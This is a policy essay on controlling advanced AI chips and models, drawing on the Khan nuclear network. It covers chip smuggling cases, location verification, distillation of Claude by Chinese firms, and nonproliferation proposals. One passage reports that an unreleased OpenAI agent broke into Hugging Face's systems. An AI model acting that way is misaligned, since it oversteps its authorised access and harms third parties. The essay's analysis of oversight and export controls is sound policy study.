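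CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. The estimate extrapolates from a few known cases, so it is best read as a range. Its effect on policy depends on where in that range the true figure lies, because smuggling would be a minor problem at 1 percent but one of China's main sources of computing power at 40 percent.

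### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

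Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Workers assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a licence.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this as the value of the goods diverted, but the only amount the Department of Justice specifically says went to China is at least $510 million worth, between late April and mid-May 2025. At $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the order for 2,400 H100s, that is roughly 10,000 chips. If the allegation is right, one group diverted about as many chips in a few weeks as the low end of the CNAS estimate for all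 of 2024. This makes the low end look doubtful, although the two figures are for different years.

Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and ordered audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had room for all its servers. Khan had a similar advantage at his laboratory, where the security staff reported to him.

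For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number labels as they prepared some of the dummies again for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

The department has not said what first alerted investigators. The footage is strong evidence of the deception, but the charges came ten months after the $510 million in servers allegedly left for China.

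Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court record cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, China Economic Review reported in *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive said the three had deceived the company.

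In a separate case, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

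Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts its history, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese companies abroad, a new Singaporean firm took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers, no experience of running data centres and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. It later signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as a customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

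In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US trade restrictions, may have been one of them. McGuire points out that the rules do not prohibit selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He had an obvious interest in this answer, since criminal liability under export law often depends on what the seller knew. He had also had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but said he gave that person no confidential information. No court has ruled on the Megaspeed allegations.

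Even if Huang's account is true, the controls do not require a company that stops dealing with a suspicious buyer to make sure that its other customers also stop. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tried to fix this problem among governments in 1992, when members promised to tell each other about dual-use sales they had refused. CNAS has proposed that chip sellers notify the government of each export, re-export and change of owner, which would let officials follow a chip past its first buyer.

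### Checking where chips are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). It had not become law by early December, but supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

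The Commerce Department could choose from methods including inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies and signals from the chips themselves. In the signal method, a trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, because busy networks also cause delays. But if a chip fails its checks, officials know which chip to look for and who exported it.

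A check that required servers to answer a signal would have been useful in the Super Micro case. The dummy servers were non-working copies meant to fool an inspector who counted boxes and read labels, and they could not have answered. Written assurances would have added little, since Company-1 was allegedly already supplying false documents.

Inspections could also be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. The alleged staging of dummy servers before two inspections supports this objection. Rehman adds that nuclear inspectors rely on random visits or very short notice, which is only partly true because the IAEA usually announces routine visits in advance. The bill would also give the department up to a year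 to impose the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. But the company already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor chips across data centres. Huang told the Senate that the tool helps detect smuggling, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

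### Using chips without importing them

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. It can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, train a model there and download the result. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so a location check does not detect this use. Before November 2026 the controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese companies but largely did not cover such rentals.

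The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that connected data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips to recommend products and posts.

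The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The licence requirement may be more effective than the limit on renting, because it does not depend on what the seller knows. Officials can examine a company like Megaspeed before it receives any chips. The limit on renting has the same weakness as a catch-all control, since a data centre may not know that a Chinese company owns its customer.

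The licences will also burden lawful buyers in those five countries. Huang argued in his testimony that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Slow licensing could push some customers towards other suppliers, although they have few alternatives for the most powerful chips.

### How the trade compares with Khan's

| Point | Khan network | AI chip smuggling | Effect on controls |
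|---|---|---|---|
| Product | About 100 kinds of part for each P-2 | Complete servers | Chips are easier to recognise but useful on arrival |
| Makers | Ordinary engineering firms could make most parts | A handful of companies make the leading chips | Governments can regulate chips closer to the source |
| Private profit | Tahir said he handled $85 million from Libya | $2.5 billion of sales to one alleged front company | Chip smugglers have far more to gain |
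| Transit hubs | Mainly Dubai | Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand | Both trades exploited places with weaker checks |
| Penalties | Most key figures never faced a court | Up to 20 years for conspiring to break US export law | Chip smugglers face longer sentences if caught |
| Access without shipment | None, since the customer needs the machines | Customers can rent chips over the internet | Border controls miss part of the trade |

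The controls are easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips. Khan could buy centrifuge parts from ordinary workshops, but nobody can assemble an H100 that way. Chinese companies have tried to get around the controls by having their own chips made abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC told the US government in 2024 that it might have produced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and the November rule tightened the checks on such orders.

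An incomplete delivery is worth much more to a buyer of AI chips than to a buyer of centrifuges. Libya's crates of centrifuge parts were useless without rotors, but every smuggled server adds some computing power, even if officials stop later shipments. A chip buyer also needs much less help, because many engineers already know how to run a data centre.

Centrifuge controls had more international support than AI chip controls do. Resolution 1540 has required every UN member to control exports of nuclear-related goods since 2004, but it does not require any country to stop AI chips bound for China. Malaysia and Singapore must decide how far to help enforce an American policy. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that media linked to Nvidia chips, in a case involving $390 million of transactions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has said it will consider import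 restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

Longer prison sentences deter smugglers only if they expect to get caught. The Center for a New American Security found that earlier smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to penalties. It also estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million a year for enforcement.

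### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Of 22 notable models that Chinese developers had trained by 2025 on known hardware, only two used Chinese chips. This shows that Chinese developers could still get foreign hardware, but not how much was smuggled, because some of the chips had entered China legally. Several sellers told reporters that restricted chips were easy to obtain. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

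The same estimate can also be used to defend the controls. At the median, about 90 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024 came from sources other than smuggling, mainly H20s, which the United States then allowed, and chips designed by Huawei. The United States could restrict the H20 without catching smugglers, and it did so the following April. More computing power lets a developer train larger models and run more copies of them, so controls that stop only some of the chips still have an effect. Smuggling also takes time and money, and a buyer who depends on it cannot be sure of the next delivery.

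In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in March that China was behind but willing to pay a lot to catch up. The gap cannot show whether the controls worked, because American companies were ahead before the controls began, and Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad and learn from the outputs of American models. Supporters can still argue that China would have caught up without the controls, and critics can answer that four years of restrictions have gained only a few months.

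Smuggling has probably weakened the controls considerably without making them useless. That conclusion would be hard to defend if the true number of smuggled chips were near the top of the CNAS range. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire considered his answers evasive. McGuire wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres.

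## 2023–2026: AI models that can be copied, and proposals borrowed from nuclear controls

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer can use to train AI models. They do less to keep a developer from using a model that another company has already trained, because a finished model is a file. The file mainly contains the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

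A model's abilities can spread without any shipment. A thief can copy the weights, a competitor can train a new model on the old one's answers, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Someone who has a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Khan's partners also put centrifuge and weapon designs on computer disks, but a customer still had to make and assemble thousands of centrifuges.

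### Theft of model weights

The American research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND warned that adequate security would take far more investment than companies were on course to make.

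Companies do not publish their levels, so outsiders have to guess. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached level 3. The FAR.AI talk *Security* placed most leading companies between levels 2 and 3, and the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. These estimates suggest that a determined government could steal a leading model, though they do not show that anyone has. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a standard for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

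Khan, who visited an enrichment plant without clearance, was the kind of insider that level 3 should stop. Model weights are easier to protect from such an insider than centrifuge drawings were, because a company can keep the weights on a few secured servers and let its staff use the model without handling the weights themselves.

Know-how is harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that training techniques are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They mainly propose dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the strictest levels, a company would also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 technology rules had a similar gap because they didn't cover what engineers remembered.

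### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer never receives the stronger model's weights and still needs chips for training, but can skip much of the research behind the original. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

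In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded by publication.

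By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including the same three. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Moonshot's total for those months was over 23 million, compared with the 3.4 million reported in February. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

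Several details resemble Khan's trade, though Anthropic does not make the comparison. MiniMax allegedly resold access to American models through a shell company with no visible link to itself. Anthropic believes the shell company was meant to collect customers' exchanges for training. Henk Slebos's Swiss letterbox company had hidden a buyer in much the same way. Another company, Zhipu, reportedly gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards against misuse in hacking, then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. Pakistan's buyers had also turned to another supplier when one refused them.

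Anthropic is the alleged victim, competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the accusations. It did explain that it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, it said that some request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. This makes the general charge credible. But a count of exchanges does not show how much they improved any model, so it cannot support Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

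### The dispute over Kimi K3

The best-known accusation concerns Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation "a heist".

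Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new model in 15 days would be a world record.

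Xian's point makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It does not rule out that Moonshot added some of them late in training, and it has no bearing on whether Moonshot used older Claude models. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers from May to July to train its own models. But Anthropic named Opus, an older and less powerful line of Claude models, as the main source and did not mention K3. The only attempt it described to collect Fable's answers was Zhipu's.

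The public evidence therefore supports a general charge of distilling Claude against Moonshot more strongly than it supports Kratsios's specific charge. The Dutch government reached a similar public verdict on Khan in 1980, when it found the allegations against him plausible but not proven.

The evidence about K3 cannot settle the legal question of whether distillation is theft. Anthropic's complaint is based on broken terms of service, false identities and stolen payment cards. Like many of Khan's suppliers, an AI company that answers a distiller's questions is selling an ordinary product to a customer who has hidden what it is for.

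### Open release and falling costs

K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, regardless of what Moonshot trained it on. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were gaining users abroad and that Americans were debating whether to ban them. The ChinaTechNews commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) objected that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using the models. That objection seems right, if incomplete, because a government cannot recall copies that are already abroad.

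Running a large model still takes hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each the file is about 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs about 35 of them just to hold the model. At $50,000 each, the price in one reported smuggling order, they would cost about $1.75 million, far less than Libya paid the Khan network for a plant that never worked.

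Open release also helps defenders. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face said it had used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to respond to the break-in. If governments had kept such models off the internet, the company would have had fewer tools that it could run and control on its own.

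Even without theft, distillation or open release, other developers eventually reach the same level because training a model to that level takes less computing power over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes an amount *C* of computing power today, a developer could match it after *t* months with about *C* × 2^(−*t*/8), which is an eighth of the original amount after two years and a sixty-fourth after four.

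At that rate, limiting a developer to an eighth of the leader's computing power would delay it by about two years in reaching any given level. The leader would also advance in that time, so the control could preserve a gap between them without stopping the developer from eventually gaining a particular dangerous ability. The figures stop in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. Centrifuges have spread far more slowly. Iran took 19 years to get from its first purchase to its first enrichment.

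### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explicitly compare their proposals for AI with nuclear controls. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt formerly ran Google and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They propose nonproliferation to deal with "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states that might use AI to make biological weapons or attack essential systems such as power grids.

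They would start with chips, which they want governments to treat "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the declared stock, and cameras that reveal tampering would watch them between visits. The chips could also confirm their own location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

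They propose starting there because they believe computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used in training and scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can count them.

They propose stricter access rules, staff vetting and shared intelligence about hackers to protect weights and research ideas. They do not try to stop the most capable states, because they argue that closing every route for espionage would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese citizens at American AI companies. They worry more about public release, because a published model remains permanently available to terrorists. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist,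 drawing on the treaty that bans biological weapons.

The last set of measures applies to models that companies offer online. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter the models' answers and check customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive abilities. Governments would test these safeguards. A developer would be partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm.

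These measures fit Khan's customers fairly well. Libya and North Korea were the kind of small, isolated states that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, and Libya depended on what others would sell it. But the plan works only if China also keeps powerful models from such buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has its own reasons to do this, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear material. That may be true of a model that could help make a pathogen, but those reasons have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their strongest general models.

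### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why the comparison works better for chips than for models. Governments can detect large data centres, deny people chips, measure computing power and regulate the few companies that dominate chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models that need little computing power might be dangerous, and chip controls would miss them.

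The Khan network's computer disks had already posed this problem for the IAEA, whose accounting can reveal missing uranium but not a copied file.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that nonproliferation is a poor way to address AI misuse. She said society should instead use the time before a dangerous ability becomes widespread to adapt to it.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and would use the time it gains to strengthen essential systems and stockpile protective equipment. The disagreement is largely about how much effort to put into lengthening the delay, and the answer depends on how much defenders can do in that time.

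Since the best Chinese models are only months behind and many are open-weight, the delay may be short. A few months may be enough to find and repair many software flaws, especially with the new model's help, but not to develop and distribute vaccines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar point about biology, where detecting a threat and preparing countermeasures take longer. Toner's advice therefore seems strongest for cyberattacks, while the case for restricting release is strongest for models that could help someone make a pathogen.

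### An NPT for chips

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would copy nuclear institutions more closely. He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to set safety and security standards for companies that train the most powerful models and to monitor whether countries apply them. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet the agency's standards, much as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports.

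The agreement would bind its member states and, through their laws, the companies that make and sell the chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and the manufacturer TSMC. Sellers would report each transfer. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would check suppliers and data centres at random. Chips made later would include features that confirm their location.

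Belfield thinks this could be easier than controlling nuclear goods. He notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

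He compares training a model with enriching uranium. On that comparison, chips are closer to centrifuges than to uranium, because they are the machines that carry out the process. His registry would therefore cover the machines, which the nuclear safeguards of the 1970s left out. His agreement would also apply the same conditions to every buyer, unlike the early trigger-list rules.

Belfield acknowledges several objections. Like the NPT, the agreement would divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. It would probably increase tension with China, and it would give excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. In 2024 he thought there was fairly little chip smuggling, but the allegations in the Super Micro case make that hard to maintain. He also says his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for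 large data centres.

### A Resolution 1540 for AI

The Security Council could also require every UN member to control dangerous AI models, as Resolution 1540 does for weapons-related goods. Part of this might not need a new resolution. If a government put the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon on its national control list, paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 would already require that government to control their export.

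The ban on helping private groups get weapons fits AI less well. A company that publishes a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or for what, so a court would find it hard to treat the release as assistance. A new resolution could define which models no one may publish, but the United States, China and Russia would all have to accept the definition. They have struggled to agree even on the existing committee's work programme.

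### Testing the proposals against Khan's record

Khan's network exploited private intermediaries, countries that the rules did not treat as suppliers, and designs that people could copy without leaving a trace. The table assesses the proposals against each of these three problems.

| Proposal | Who must comply | What someone would check | Private intermediary | New supplier country | Copied file |
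|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's chip agreement | Member states and their chip companies | Registry, changes of owner, random audits | Likely to notice, if sellers report resales | Misses a chip maker outside the agreement | Misses it |
| Chip licences proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues | Sellers and owners of chips in states that adopt them | Location of chips, by inspection, camera or signal | Likely to notice missing chips | Misses a chip maker outside the system | Misses it |
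| Customer checks in the same strategy | AI companies | Identity of customers | May miss a shell company | Misses models from other companies | Misses it |
| Ban on releasing expert-virologist models | Governments that agree to it | Abilities of a model before release | Does not apply to secret sales | Works only if that country joins | Prevents open publication but cannot recall copies |
| A resolution like 1540 | All UN members | Mainly whether national laws exist | Makes the trade illegal, but police need a tip | Covers it in law | Covers it in law but cannot detect it |

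The chip proposals would work best against intermediaries. Belfield's registry could have shown officials that chips were collecting at Megaspeed in Singapore. Random audits would matter as much as the records, because the Super Micro case allegedly involved dummy servers. Neither the registry nor the audits would detect MiniMax's alleged shell company, because it needed only an internet connection and customers.

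New suppliers are a greater problem for models than for chips. Pakistan became a supplier of centrifuges only after years of buying and copying. China is still trying to match the best foreign chips, but its companies already supply strong models worldwide. A ban on releasing such models would leave out their main publisher if China did not join.

Copying a model's weights is easiest to detect while it is happening. A file as large as K3's takes time to move, and a company can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold its weights. None of the proposals gives inspectors a way to find a copy once it is elsewhere.
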